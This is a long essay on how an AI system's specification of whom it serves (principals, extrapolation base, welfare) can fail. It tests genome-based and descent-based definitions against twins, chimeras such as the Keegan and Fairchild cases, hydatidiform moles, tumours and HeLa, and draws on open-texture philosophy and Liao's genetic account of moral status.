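# Biological edge cases as tests of how to specify whom an AI should serve

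## The question and how a definition can fail

An AI system built to serve people needs a way to determine who those people are. The rule, list, model or procedure that does this is the system's *specification* of whom it serves. Designers have phrased it in terms of "humans", "persons" or "moral patients", the philosophers' term for beings that matter morally for their own sake. The choice of word makes little difference in ordinary life, because nearly everyone an AI deals with is a single living body with a human genome, two human parents and one mind, and a specification based on any one of these features picks out the same individuals as one based on another.

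Biology supplies cases in which features that usually occur together are found separately. Identical twins share one genome. A chimera has cells from two or more fertilised eggs, or from two species. A hydatidiform mole, or molar pregnancy, is an abnormal product of conception that grows as placental tissue, and a complete mole contains no embryo. Laboratories have also produced cloned embryos, made by putting the nucleus of a body cell into an egg whose own nucleus has been removed, and embryo models, which grow from stem cells and resemble early embryos but involve no fertilisation. Conjoined twins share parts of one body. An upload, a computer emulation of a particular person's brain, is still hypothetical; it might have a mind but would have no genome. Embryologists, bioethicists and judges have argued about most of these cases for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI.

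A short exchange in 2015 brought the two subjects together. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, had sponsored the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong to go on a solitary retreat to think up ways of controlling AI. The retreat produced sixteen ideas, according to MIRI's *Recent AI control brainstorming by Stuart Armstrong* (2015). One was that an AI's predictive model of people could serve as its definition of "human", in a post that Armstrong's index, *New(ish) AI control ideas*, dates to 25 March 2015. One reader thought this was backwards, since recognising humans is easier than predicting them, and offered a definition by descent. It starts from a time, such as the present, when people do not commonly manipulate genomes. Everyone genetically human at that time is human, and so are all their descendants by the natural process, with some constraints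 on each life since conception to rule out tampering.

The reply was that this looked very hard. Such a definition seemed likely to count a molar pregnancy as a person, a pair of identical twins as one person, and a chimera as two. It was also unclear how anyone could rule out in advance the manipulations that future humans or AIs might learn to perform. As a fallback, the reader suggested including only the genetic humans alive at the start and trusting them to care about their own descendants. The reply was that this would be easier, but the AI would still have to find the "same" person at a later date without picking up stray skin cells and amputated limbs, and a genetic test would have trouble with clones.

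Nobody in the discussion worked the cases through. It helps to separate the objections, which are of three kinds. The molar pregnancy raises doubt about whether something belongs to the group. Twins and chimeras raise doubt about how many members there are. The limb and the clone raise doubt about which later thing is the person from before. How much any of these errors matters depends on what the AI does for the members.

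### What "serve" can mean

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests or well-being, and moral values. These lead to different results for the same person. King Midas got exactly what he asked for but not what he intended. An AI agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. People with an addiction reveal through their behaviour a preference for something that harms them.

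When the question is whom the AI serves, Gabriel's first five items reduce to three relationships. An AI can follow a party's instructions, in which case that party is its *principal*. It can give weight to a being's wishes, whether or not the being ever issues an instruction; some proposals have the AI work out what people would want after better information and more thought, and the set of beings whose idealised wishes go into that calculation is the *extrapolation base*. Or it can protect a being's welfare, which requires only that things can go well or badly for that being. (Values, the sixth item, concern what the AI ought to do overall, and they may include duties of all three sorts.)

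These groups overlap only partly. A newborn has welfare and simple wishes but gives no instructions. A company gives instructions that an AI may properly follow, although few people think a company can suffer. So "whom should the AI serve?" has up to three answers for one system, and an objection that rules out a criterion for one purpose may not rule it out for another.

Gabriel raises the question of membership mainly in terms of whose interests count: whether only people now alive or also those not yet born, and whether only humans or also animals and other sentient life. Gabriel observes in a footnote that an AI aligned with present people's preferences would show some concern for future people, because present people care about them, but that this concern probably weakens for the distant future. The fallback in the 2015 exchange relies on the same mechanism and has the same weakness,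 because descendants count only as long as someone on the original list, or someone that person cares about, still cares about them.

If an AI learns its goals instead of being given a list, whoever chooses the data it learns from is still specifying whom it should serve. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. Gabriel points out that the designer must still choose whose behaviour to include and whether, for example, to leave out people who are manifestly unethical.

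### Inclusion, counting and tracking

A specification may have to settle up to three things: whether a given thing is in the group (*inclusion*), how many individuals there are (*counting*), and which later being is the same individual as an earlier one (*tracking*). Some tasks require only inclusion. An AI that controls a water supply and is ordered not to poison anyone has to know that there are people downstream, but not how many. An AI that hands out rations or votes also has to count. One that keeps promises, records consent or obeys standing instructions has to track, because it must know whether the person withdrawing consent on Friday is the person who gave it on Monday.

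A rule can do one of these jobs well and fail at another. Take "one human genome, one person", and apply it to two adult identical twins. Each has a human genome, so the rule includes both and inclusion comes out right. They have the same genome, so the rule counts one person where there are two, and an election run on it would give the twins a single vote between them. Tracking fails as well: if one twin borrows money, a genetic match leads just as readily to the other. Embryologists met the counting problem in their own work. Each twin is clearly an embryo in its own right, as NHMRC's *‘Human Embryo’* (2006) points out, so that no biological definition can demand a *unique* genome. (The NHMRC is Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, and this discussion paper was its attempt at such a definition.)

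Counting can be difficult even when nobody disputes inclusion. *How many organisms during a pregnancy?* argues that philosophers of biology have overlooked pregnancy, the most familiar hard case. One of them used a normal, healthy puppy as an example of an unproblematic individual, specifying that it had no twin, transplanted organ or tumour. The paper replies that a pregnant dog would have been just as interesting. Everyone agrees that a pregnant dog is alive and is a dog, but it remains open whether to count one organism or several.

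### From fertilisation to the primitive streak

Most of the biological cases arise in roughly the first two weeks of development, and several proposed criteria depend on what happens then. A *genome* is an organism's full set of DNA. In a human body cell, most of it is in the nucleus, in 46 chromosomes, half of which come from each parent. A small portion comes from the egg and is in the mitochondria, the structures outside the nucleus that supply the cell with energy.

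*Fertilisation* brings the two halves together and takes most of a day. In the NHMRC's account, the sperm first penetrates the egg's coat. The egg then completes its last round of chromosome sorting and expels the surplus in a tiny cell, the polar body. Nine to twelve hours after first contact, two separate packets of DNA, the pronuclei, become visible inside the egg, one from each parent. The parental genomes cannot mix until the membranes around the pronuclei dissolve, at about 20 hours. Between 20 and 22 hours, the two sets of chromosomes line up together, which is called *syngamy*. The first cell division usually follows one to three hours later. From syngamy until that division, the single cell is a *zygote*. An observer cannot confirm syngamy in a living zygote until the division begins, so if a rule applies "from syngamy", no one can tell at the time that it has started to apply.

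The cells then divide about every 18 hours while their total size stays the same, so each generation of cells is smaller than the last. On days 2 and 3 there are two, four, then eight cells. By about the fourth division they are packed too tightly for an embryologist to count, and the ball is now called a *morula*. Between days 4 and 7 it fills with fluid and becomes a *blastocyst*, where two cell types first appear: a single outer layer, which later forms much of the placenta, and an inner clump called the inner cell mass. The blastocyst hatches from the egg coat and starts to burrow into the wall of the womb. By days 12 to 14 implantation is complete, and the inner cells have formed a disc two layers thick.

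At about day 15 a faint line called the *primitive streak* appears on the disc. It marks the start of gastrulation, the rearrangement of cells that lays down the body plan, and all the later tissue of the embryo and foetus develops from it. Until around that time a single conceptus can still split into twins. The NHMRC calls the streak's appearance the earliest point at which a multicellular structure exists that will uniquely develop into the new individual.

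Scientists agree much more on this sequence than on what to call its stages. In the broad usage, which the public shares, an embryo exists from fertilisation until the end of the eighth week, when it becomes a foetus. In the restricted usage, it is only a *conceptus* until gastrulation, because most of it will become placenta and membranes, and nobody can yet identify the cells that will form the child. The NHMRC criticised both usages, partly because each described a period of time without defining what develops during it. Embryologists had also normally assumed the union of egg and sperm, but by 2005 there were nuclear transfer and *parthenotes*, eggs that a laboratory has stimulated to divide without sperm. The NHMRC's working party therefore wrote a new definition. Progress Educational Trust's *Defining the human embryo* praised the working party's paper for its summary of the science,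 but described the working party as having pressed on "perhaps unwisely", because its paper clearly showed that scientists could not agree.

### Why no definition covers every case

There is a philosophical argument that even a more careful working party could improve a definition only so far. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann set it out in 1945 under the name *open texture*. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) gives an exact version. A predicate P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that the established use of P and all the non-linguistic facts together do not determine whether P applies to *a*. Waismann's opening example is a cat next door that later grows to gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. English speakers have never done or said anything that settles whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

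Shapiro and Roberts quote an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn that is closer to the subject of this report. The word "mother" used to have a definite meaning. Then technology made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the pregnancy and a third to bring up the child. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to ask which of them is the real mother, because the word was never meant to distinguish between them.

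Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but anyone can make it precise by stipulating a height (Shapiro and Roberts suggest 1.835 metres), because we already know the scale on which the doubtful cases lie. People who used the word "mother" in 1900 did not know that there was a scale. A specification can have both problems. Lawrence and Brazier (2018), in *Legally Human?*, discuss descendants altered step by step over generations of enhancement, and ask where anyone could draw the line between a great-great-great-grandchild who is simply human and one who has become something else. That is mainly a case of vagueness, because a legislature could draw an arbitrary but clear line, whereas it could not have drawn one for embryo models before anybody had thought of them.

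The usual objection draws on a view associated with the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, that "gold" and other natural-kind terms refer to whatever shares the underlying nature of the standard samples. Science finds out what that nature is. If "human" is such a word, then the hard cases have answers, and an AI good at science would discover them. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they note that classification serves purposes: a cook puts tomatoes with lettuce and a botanist puts them with oranges. They add that biologists study creatures on this planet, or at least ones with similar evolutionary histories, and don't need concepts that decide every possible case. Their reply seems to me strong enough for someone writing a specification, even if Putnam's view is right, because discovering that something belongs to *Homo sapiens* would still leave open whether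 to protect it, count it once or take orders from it.

Ben-Yami has a different complaint, that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. A question having no right answer is different from nobody having foreseen it. The criticism matters for the philosophy of language, but less to a designer, who has a problem in either case.

Shapiro and Roberts also explain that ordinary words work well while speakers' background assumptions hold, for instance that the woman who produces the egg is the woman who gives birth. Open texture often comes to light when such an assumption fails. In *Crude measures*, posted two days after the proposal about models, Armstrong defines a crude measure as one that succeeds only because of features of the world that its user has not specified. The politicians behind the atomic bomb, for example, knew no nuclear physics. They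 gave money and administrators to a group of scientists and got a bomb, but the same policy twenty years earlier would not have produced one. Recognising people by their DNA is crude in this sense because it works only while each genome goes with one body and one mind.

When a word does break down, its users can repair it. Shapiro and Roberts say the community can decide the new cases one way or the other, let the word take on several senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". Armstrong came to a similar view about concepts in general. His example in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) is temperature, which has at least two successor concepts, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. "Human" may have several successors too. But all these repairs need people who notice the breakdown and can still change how the word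 works, and a definition fixed inside an AI may remain in force when there are no longer such people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates the result by imagining humans who serve ants and hold the Ant Hill sacred. They colonise the galaxy to keep the ants safe, but they never alter an ant hill or take an ant along, because that would violate the concept.

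The problem is older in law. In a passage that Zeifert quotes in *Rethinking Hart*, Waismann says that terms have open texture because we cannot completely foresee the conditions in which we will use them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied this idea to legislation, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but its drafters did not foresee a child arriving with an electrically driven toy, so they never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's play. Hart argues that their aim was itself unsettled, so somebody has to choose, since consulting that aim more carefully will not produce the answer.

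Lawyers distinguish *rules* from *standards* by when someone decides what the law requires. A speed limit is a rule because the drafter decides almost everything beforehand, and a police officer needs only a speed reading to apply it. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and a judge decides afterwards what it required on that road in that weather. People can know in advance what a rule requires, but the rule will catch some harmless conduct, miss some dangerous conduct and reward those who keep just within it. Standards can adapt to new cases, but the outcome then depends on the judge.

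"Serve every being with a human genome" is a rule, and "serve every being that matters morally" is a standard. The trade-off between them is harsher for an AI than for a court, because appeal courts and a legislature can overrule a judge. An AI that applies the standard with nobody to overrule it chooses whom it works for, while a fixed rule leaves that choice to the designers, who know the least about the cases that will come up.

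### Failing gracefully

Since some errors will get through, it makes sense to compare specifications by the errors they lead to. An error is graceful to the extent that people notice it, it does little harm, nobody can cause it on purpose, and someone can undo it.

Adult twins who receive one ballot between them will complain on polling day and expose the error, but an embryo or a being whom the AI has left out of every record cannot. Conitzer suspects that errors by a superintelligent AI could escape notice altogether. In one of the ant stories, humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm millions of them and release them next to the ant colonies. The ants lack the concept of a farm and could not understand what had gone wrong even if someone tried to tell them.

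How much harm a misclassification does depends on what "serve" means. A delivery robot that mistakes a shop-window dummy for a person may stop for no reason, whereas the opposite mistake may kill someone. It also matters whether people can produce an edge case deliberately, not just how often it occurs by accident. A case that arises once in a million births does little damage to a head count, and accidental errors like this usually stay rare. But if the count determines votes or money and a laboratory learns to produce the case on demand, the error will not stay rare.

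English law offers a fairly encouraging example of repair. Louise Brown's birth in 1978, the first after in vitro fertilisation, made it obvious that embryos could exist outside the body, but the law had no category for them. Lawrence and Brazier describe a legal vacuum that lasted until the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990. The repair took twelve years even though the gap was conspicuous, a committee of inquiry reported on it, and Parliament could legislate throughout, and no statute could help embryos that had already perished.

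### The cost of including and the cost of leaving out

Doubtful cases call for a decision before the doubt is gone. Suppose a designer gives probability *p* to the claim that some being is a moral patient. Leaving it out is a mistake only if the claim is true, so the expected cost of exclusion is *p* × (cost of wrongly excluding). Letting it in is a mistake only if the claim is false, so the expected cost of inclusion is (1 − *p*) × (cost of wrongly including). The designer should include the being if

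*p* × (cost of wrongly excluding) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of wrongly including).

If *p* = 0.02 and the harms of wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion are 100 and 1, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.98, so the being is included even though it is 98 per cent likely not to matter. The break-even probability is the harm of wrongful inclusion divided by the sum of the two harms, which here is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. If wrongful exclusion were only ten times as bad as wrongful inclusion, the break-even probability would rise to 1/11, about 9 per cent, and the same being would be excluded.

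Here *p* has to measure doubt about whether the being matters, not about whether the word "human" applies to it, because the word's open texture may mean there is no fact about whether it applies.

When the aim is to protect welfare, it is often reasonable to treat wrongful exclusion as much worse than wrongful inclusion. Wrongful exclusion can lead to suffering or death for a being with no other defender, while wrongful inclusion may only waste some care. But inclusion sometimes has more serious consequences. A ban on research with an entity whose status is in doubt deprives patients of the help that research would have brought, and guaranteeing the entity scarce medical treatment uses more resources than promising not to harm it.

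When the question is who gets a vote, both sides of the inequality change. Wrongful exclusion does less harm than before, because a being without a vote can still be protected, as children are. Wrongful inclusion does more harm, because every extra vote takes influence from the others and because someone else must choose for a being that cannot. If the two harms are equal, the break-even probability is one half, and *p* = 0.02 is far below that.

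The harm from wrongly including beings also grows with their number, which the simple inequality does not account for. Suppose there are 1,000 undisputed voters, and a laboratory produces 1,001 doubtful beings, each with *p* = 0.02, and votes on their behalf. Every one of them passes the 1 per cent test that suited welfare, so the laboratory wins every election, although the expected number of genuine moral patients among them is only about 20. Giving each being a vote of weight *p* reduces the bloc to about 20 votes, but the laboratory regains its majority if it makes fifty times as many beings. If principals give instructions instead of voting, one being wrongly accepted as a principal can direct the whole system.

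## Having a human genome

A genetic rule is attractive because a technician can apply it with a few cells and a sequencing machine, without forming a view about minds or rights. The rule has two versions. Under the inclusion version, anything alive whose cells contain a human genome is in the group. Under the counting version, "one genome, one person", there are as many persons as there are distinct human genomes among living things, and a later being is the same person as an earlier one if their genomes match. Someone could accept only the first version, but molar pregnancies are a problem for both.

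### Molar pregnancies

A complete mole starts with an egg that has lost its own chromosomes. *Defects in meiosis I contribute to the genesis of androgenetic hydatidiform moles* describes how this can happen in mice. In mice without the gene *Hfm1*, the spindle, which separates chromosomes, often lay parallel to the egg's surface instead of at right angles. Some eggs expelled the whole spindle and all their chromosomes into the polar body, which normally takes only the surplus. The researchers had already seen this in mice with a different faulty gene, so they think it plausible in women too.

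A sperm then brings 23 chromosomes into the empty egg, and these double to make 46. If the sperm carried an X chromosome, the result is 46,XX, written as the total followed by the sex chromosomes. If it carried a Y, the cell has no X and soon dies. Sometimes two sperm enter instead, which can also produce 46,XY, and the NHMRC puts that type at about a tenth of complete moles. The tissue has a full set of human chromosomes, all from the father, but it does not have his genome, because each sperm carries a reshuffled half of it. A genetic test therefore finds a new human individual, apparently female in most cases.

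*Imprinting* prevents an embryo from forming. Eggs and sperm put different chemical marks on their DNA, so for a small set of genes only the mother's copy or only the father's copy is active. With two paternal sets and no maternal one, placental tissue overgrows and nothing else develops. Doctors remove it because 15 to 20 per cent of complete moles progress to invasive or cancerous disease (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *NLRP7 in Hydatidiform Mole and Gestational Trophoblastic Neoplasia*). An AI that protected everything with a human genome would have to oppose the operation.

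In a partial mole, the egg keeps its chromosomes, and either two sperm fertilise it or one sperm's chromosomes double, so the total is usually 69. A partial mole normally contains some foetal tissue, and the NHMRC notes that doctors have reported live births, though these are uncommon. Its genome is further from normal than a complete mole's, yet only the partial mole contains anything most people would consider a candidate for membership.

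Moles are not especially rare. Xue and colleagues give recent rates of roughly 1 to 2 per 1,000 pregnancies in Europe and North America and up to about 10 per 1,000 in parts of South and South-East Asia. Some of the variation comes from differences in detection. *Appraisal of hydatidiform mole incidence and registration rates in Ireland* found 2.86 moles per 1,000 births nationally but 3.92 at the study's own centre. Partial moles explain the gap (one in 484 births nationally against one in 296 at the centre), perhaps because other laboratories had less access to tests that count sets of chromosomes.

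Requiring exactly 46 chromosomes would be a poor fix, because it would still include the complete mole and would exclude people with Down syndrome, who have 47, and people with Turner syndrome, who have 45. *Debate*, an article on the resuscitation of very premature infants, makes the more basic objection that a fact such as having 46 chromosomes has no moral relevance.

Requiring one set of chromosomes from each parent would exclude the ordinary complete mole, but not the few complete moles that have chromosomes from both parents. *Novel mutations of maternal effect gene thyroid hormone receptor interactor 13* (Zhan, Yang and Wang, 2025) describes a 43-year-old patient who had had two complete moles and a miscarriage. The best-known cause of such two-parent moles is a defect in both of a woman's copies of the gene *NLRP7*. Egg and sperm join normally, but the egg's DNA lacks the maternal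 marks, so the mother's set behaves like a second paternal set. *Absence of Maternal Methylation in Biparental Hydatidiform Moles* reports that three such patients had normal children after using donated eggs.

It is hard for a rule based on DNA sequence to include the woman and exclude the mole. She is a person, though both her copies of the gene are defective. The mole will normally have inherited a working copy from its father, so its sequence at this gene is healthier than hers. The fault arose when the egg was being prepared, and the DNA sequence does not record it.

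### Two genomes in one person

The kind of chimera relevant here begins as fraternal twins. The ovaries release two eggs, a different sperm fertilises each, and the two embryos fuse early in development. One person is born with two cell lines that differ genetically as much as two siblings do. Most such people probably never find out, and nobody knows how many there are.

*Disputed maternity leading to identification of tetragametic chimerism* (Yu, Kruskall and colleagues, 2002, *New England Journal of Medicine*) describes the case of Karen Keegan, who discovered her chimerism because she needed a kidney. The hospital typed her family's HLA genes, which the immune system uses to tell the body's own cells from foreign ones. These genes sit close together on one chromosome, so a child usually inherits them as a block, or haplotype, one from each parent. Each of Keegan's three sons should have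 carried one of her two haplotypes, but two did not, and a nurse told her by telephone that they could not be hers.

*Giving Birth to Someone Else's Children*, Hutchison's teaching case for biology students, describes what the doctors did next. They repeated the blood tests and got similar results. They confirmed that the husband was the father and that Keegan had a normal set of chromosomes, then tested her mother and two brothers. The blog post *unusual transplant immunology case* (2014) notes that the unexplained haplotype in the two sons was identical to one carried by a brother of Keegan's, so the boys clearly belonged to her family. This led the doctors to test other parts of her body. Her blood contained one line of cells, but other tissues contained more than one, including the line that matched her sons. Keegan eventually accepted a kidney from her husband, which gave her a third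 genome, so the counting version would now make her three people.

In the same year, the state of Washington accused Lydia Fairchild of welfare fraud. She had applied for public assistance, which required DNA tests of both parents, and the cheek swabs matched the children to their father but not to her. *The Case of Lydia Fairchild and Her Chimerism (2002)*, which relies largely on a documentary about her, describes three rounds of swabs with the same result. Officials dismissed her photographs, the babies' footprint records and the father's statement that he had watched both births. She was pregnant again, so the judge sent a court officer to witness the delivery and the drawing of blood from mother and baby. Two weeks later the tests showed no match with that child either, and the judge still believed she was somehow deceiving the court.

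The third result persuaded a lawyer, Alan Tindell, to take the case, and Tindell came across the report on Keegan. Technicians found only one line of cells in Fairchild's hair, cheek, skin and blood. A sample from her cervix contained a second line, which matched the children. Her mother's DNA also matched the children's as a grandmother's would, and the judge dismissed the case.

Repeating the test did not expose the error for either woman. Suppose a laboratory spoils one sample in a hundred. If the mistakes are independent, three in a row will happen once in a million, so a prosecutor may feel certain after three matching results. But chimerism makes every cheek swab wrong in the same way. If only one woman in 100,000 were a chimera of this kind, chimerism would still be ten times as likely as three spoiled samples. The useful evidence came from relatives, other tissues and an officer who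 watched a birth. An AI with access only to more swabs would have become steadily more confident in the wrong result.

The error can affect fathers too. *A case of chimerism-induced paternity confusion* describes a man whom the standard test repeatedly excluded as the father of a child conceived from his own semen sample. Americans order more than 382,000 legal parentage tests a year, so even a very rare error will affect some families. The legal scholar David Kaye has argued that cases such as Fairchild's are exceptions and no serious obstacle to forensic work. That seems right about courts, where DNA is one kind of evidence among others, but the exceptions matter more to someone who wants DNA to define who a person is.

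A milder form of chimerism may affect nearly everyone. During pregnancy, a few cells cross between mother and foetus in both directions. *Can chimerism explain breast/ovarian cancers in BRCA non-carriers from BRCA-positive families?* describes this exchange, known as microchimerism, as probably "quite common if not ubiquitous". Under a strict reading of the counting version, most mothers would then count as at least two persons. Microchimerism also gives strange results for tracking. If a child dies while some of its cells survive in the mother, a matching human genome is still alive, so the child counts as alive under the rule. A designer could exclude stray cells by ignoring genomes found in less than, say, one in a thousand of the body's cells. But a threshold for the whole body is hard to check from a swab, and tests on four kinds of sample missed Fairchild's second cell line.

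### A count that comes out nearly right

One example group consists of a pair of identical twins, a chimera made from two fused embryos, a complete hydatidiform mole and one other person. Only the twins are related to each other, and microchimerism is ignored.

| Entry | Persons, on the usual view | Distinct genomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical twins | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Chimera | 1 | 2 | +1 |
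| Complete mole | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| One other person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | +1 |

The rule gives 5 where the usual answer is 4. An auditor who compared only the totals might put the difference down to a clerical slip, although three of the four entries are wrong. Take away the mole and both totals are 4, which looks like perfect accuracy. In general, for a population with these cases and no others,

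genomes − persons = chimeras + complete moles − pairs of identical twins,

so errors of opposite sign cancel and a large population can produce a good total by luck. The people concerned do not benefit from the cancellation. If an AI hands out one ration per genome, the twins share one ration, the chimera gets two and another goes to a mass of placental tissue.

### Tissue, tumours and cell lines

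The inclusion version has trouble with more ordinary things than moles. A severed finger stays alive for some hours, and a surgeon may be able to reattach it. Its cells have a complete human genome, and so do cells in donated blood. The counting version handles the finger better, because the finger has the same genome as its owner and adds nobody to the total. But it fails when a dead donor's kidney works for twenty years in someone else's body. The donor's genome is alive all that time, so the rule counts the donor as alive too.

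A tumour can have a different genome from the patient's. Choriocarcinoma, for example, is a cancer that grows from cells left behind by an earlier pregnancy or hydatidiform mole. The NHMRC notes that such cells undoubtedly result from the fertilisation of a human egg by a human sperm, but have no organised structure and cannot develop into a human being. If having a distinct human genome were enough to make something a person, chemotherapy would count as killing one person to save another.

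The best-known human cell line is HeLa, which researchers grew from the cervical tumour of Henrietta Lacks, an American who died in 1951. The cells have multiplied in laboratories ever since and have changed over that time. Many now have close to 80 chromosomes, and they carry DNA from the virus that caused the tumour. In 1991 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen and his colleague Virginia Maiorana proposed classifying HeLa as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*. They argued that it reproduces by itself, spreads by contaminating other cultures and has its own chromosome number. Few biologists accepted the idea. Reclassifying HeLa would have removed it from the group, but many other cultured cells have 46 ordinary chromosomes and would have stayed in.

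HeLa also shows how much depends on the word "match". Different laboratories' stocks have diverged genetically, so an exact match would make them many persons and a loose match might make them all Henrietta Lacks. A healthy body has the same problem on a smaller scale, because cells pick up mutations each time they copy their DNA. Two cells from one adult commonly differ at more places than the founding cells of two identical twins did, so a tolerance tight enough to separate the twins would also divide each twin into many persons.

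### How different is too different

Both versions also need a boundary around "human". Two unrelated people differ at roughly one DNA letter in a thousand, while a human and a chimpanzee differ at about twelve in a thousand in the stretches that can be lined up. Any cut-off between these figures would separate every living human from every living ape because nothing alive today falls in between. This reliance on a gap makes it a crude measure in Armstrong's sense. Neanderthals and other extinct relatives did fall in the gap. A passage quoted in *Moral uncertainty and the farming of human-pig chimeras* calls it "the height of bigotry" to deny such hominids moral status merely because of a species difference, and adds that species is only one of many biological groupings they and we belong to.

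A designer also has to choose what to measure the distance from. The first complete sequence of a human genome, published by an international consortium in 2022, came from a cell line grown from a complete hydatidiform mole. The consortium chose it because its two sets of chromosomes were almost identical, which made the sequence easier to assemble. An AI that ranked candidates by closeness to that sequence would rank a mole highest. If the AI instead compared each generation with its parents, it would accept any amount of change as long as it was gradual.

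Genetic distance is a poor guide because the effects of DNA differences vary so much. Thousands of changed letters may do nothing, while one missing gene can prevent a brain from developing. A more promising approach is to ask what the genes are for.

### Liao's genetic basis for moral agency

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao takes this approach in *The Basis of Human Moral Status* (2010). Liao claims that a being holds rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, the ability to act on moral reasons. It need not be a moral agent now, have the potential to become one, or belong to a species whose normal members are agents. But the genes must be *integrated* into it, which Liao defines as "activated and coordinating with each other in an appropriate way". An alien or a machine with something functionally similar would also qualify. Liao wants to cover virtually all human beings, including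 infants and people with severe intellectual disabilities, without favouring the human species as such.

Having a human genome is a condition for inclusion only. It applies to organisms already identified as separate, so each twin has rights, and a chimera does not have two sets of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a being without a human genome may have rights on other grounds.

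Liao's argument depends heavily on distinguishing damage to the genes that make up the basis from damage that only stops the basis from working. Liao's examples of the second kind are single-gene disorders in which amino acids build up and poison the brain. Many children with these disorders develop normally if they start a special diet soon after birth, so Liao concludes that the basis was intact and the disorder only undermined it.

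Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, tests the distinction with Betsy, a conscious child who can never become a moral agent because of radiation damage. Her doctors first report that the damage lies outside the relevant genes, so on Liao's account she holds rights. Months later they discover that they mixed up two children's results and that Betsy lacks one of those genes. Her experience and abilities have not changed. Grau objects that something as important as a child's moral status cannot depend on which kind of damage the laboratory found.

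Liao (2012) replies in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* that a gene for moral agency is probably necessary for a brain or for capacities such as empathy, so a being without it might not be human at all. Liao adds that Betsy could still have rights on other grounds, and that the story raises the same problem for rival theories. Grau, for example, prefers to base moral status on membership of the human species, but one can imagine a child, Carin, whose doctors find that she lacks a gene required for membership.

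The comparison with Carin is a fair answer to Grau, though Grau relies on the everyday idea of a human being, not a scientific one, and might deny that any gene could exclude her. The comparison does not help a designer much, because an AI whose only instruction is a sufficient condition has no instruction about Betsy. The designer would have to write down the "other grounds" before the AI met her. The suggestion that she may not be human is worse, because it saves the claim about virtually all humans by not counting a conscious child as one.

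Grau also argues that the account includes too much. Liao had accepted that a cabbage with the right genes properly integrated might hold rights. Grau imagines such a cabbage damaged so that it can never feel or think, and a lawnmower with equivalent hardware and software damaged in the same way. On the account, both would outrank a healthy great ape if the ape lacks the basis for moral agency. Liao answers that a cabbage changed so deeply would no longer be a cabbage, and that the damage raises a separate dispute about infants born without most of the brain. Some people doubt that those infants hold rights, so their reaction to the lawnmower may have nothing to do with its being a machine.

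These cases raise the question of why the genes should matter. Grau thinks they are valuable because they normally produce moral agency, and that this gives no reason to honour them when they cannot produce it. Liao responds that water has only instrumental value but is still of great moral importance, and that a thing can be valuable both for its effects and for itself. The water example shows that instrumental value can be important, but water matters to someone who can drink it. The example doesn't explain why the genes should keep their instrumental value when they can no longer do anything for the being that has them. Liao declines to give an independent argument for the account and doubts that anyone can defend a theory of rightholding without circularity.

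Rainbolt (2016), in a review of Liao's later book *The Right to Be Loved*, questions how Liao links genes to agency. A stillborn infant can have normal genes, so the account seems to give rights to the dead unless Liao says more about that link. Rainbolt also imagines two living infants with no mental states and no prospect of any. One has normal genes but suffered damage in mid-pregnancy, while the other has genetic defects that date from before conception. Only the first meets Liao's condition. Shelly Kagan makes a similar distinction in a proposal that DeGrazia discusses in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, giving special standing to humans who might have been persons, provided that their impairment does not come from their genetic constitution.

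Moles make the word "integrated" hard to apply. A complete mole has the genes for building a brain, and in the rare two-parent kind they come from both parents in the usual way. Liao can exclude moles by saying that those genes are never properly activated. But a zygote has not activated them either, and Rainbolt takes Liao's account to include zygotes. The natural way to separate the two is to say that the zygote's genes will build a brain if all goes well and the mole's will not, but this appeals to potential, which Liao intended to avoid.

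### How gracefully genetic rules fail

Some errors of the counting version, such as the twins' shared vote, are obvious, but others are easy to miss because they cancel out in the total or because repeated tests give the same wrong result. Fairchild knew from the start that the test was wrong, but for months that made no difference.

Wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion can both cause severe harm. Fairchild came close to losing her children. Wrongly including a hydatidiform mole or a choriocarcinoma would protect tissue that can kill the woman who carries it.

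Both versions are easy to exploit. Every new embryo brings a new genome, so a laboratory could add a thousand persons to the count by deriving cell lines from a thousand embryos and storing them in a freezer. Impersonation is even easier, because people shed DNA wherever they go. An AI that recognised its principal by genome alone would obey anyone who had a sample of that person's DNA, such as hair from a hairbrush.

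A genome test is very good evidence of who someone is, but people can correct its errors only if the AI defines a person in some other way. The Washington court treated DNA as evidence about who had given birth to the children. It trusted that evidence far too much, but a cervical sample and a grandmother's DNA could still show that the court was mistaken. If the law had defined a mother as the woman whose cheek cells match the child's, the swab results would have been correct by definition, and Tindell would have had nothing to prove.

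## Human origin, by fertilisation and descent

A designer could define human beings by descent and treat DNA as one kind of evidence for it. Lydia Fairchild's children would then be hers because they grew from her eggs, whatever her cheek cells contained. The reader in the 2015 exchange proposed a definition of this kind. Written out in full, it is a *recursion*, which builds up a set in steps:

1. Every member of a starting set is human.
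2. Anything that arises from two humans by an approved process is human.
3. Nothing else is human.

If H₀ is the starting set and Hₙ is everyone admitted after *n* generations, then Hₙ₊₁ is Hₙ plus everything that arises from members of Hₙ by an approved process. Requiring an approved process excludes clones, uploads and anything else that nobody thought to mention.

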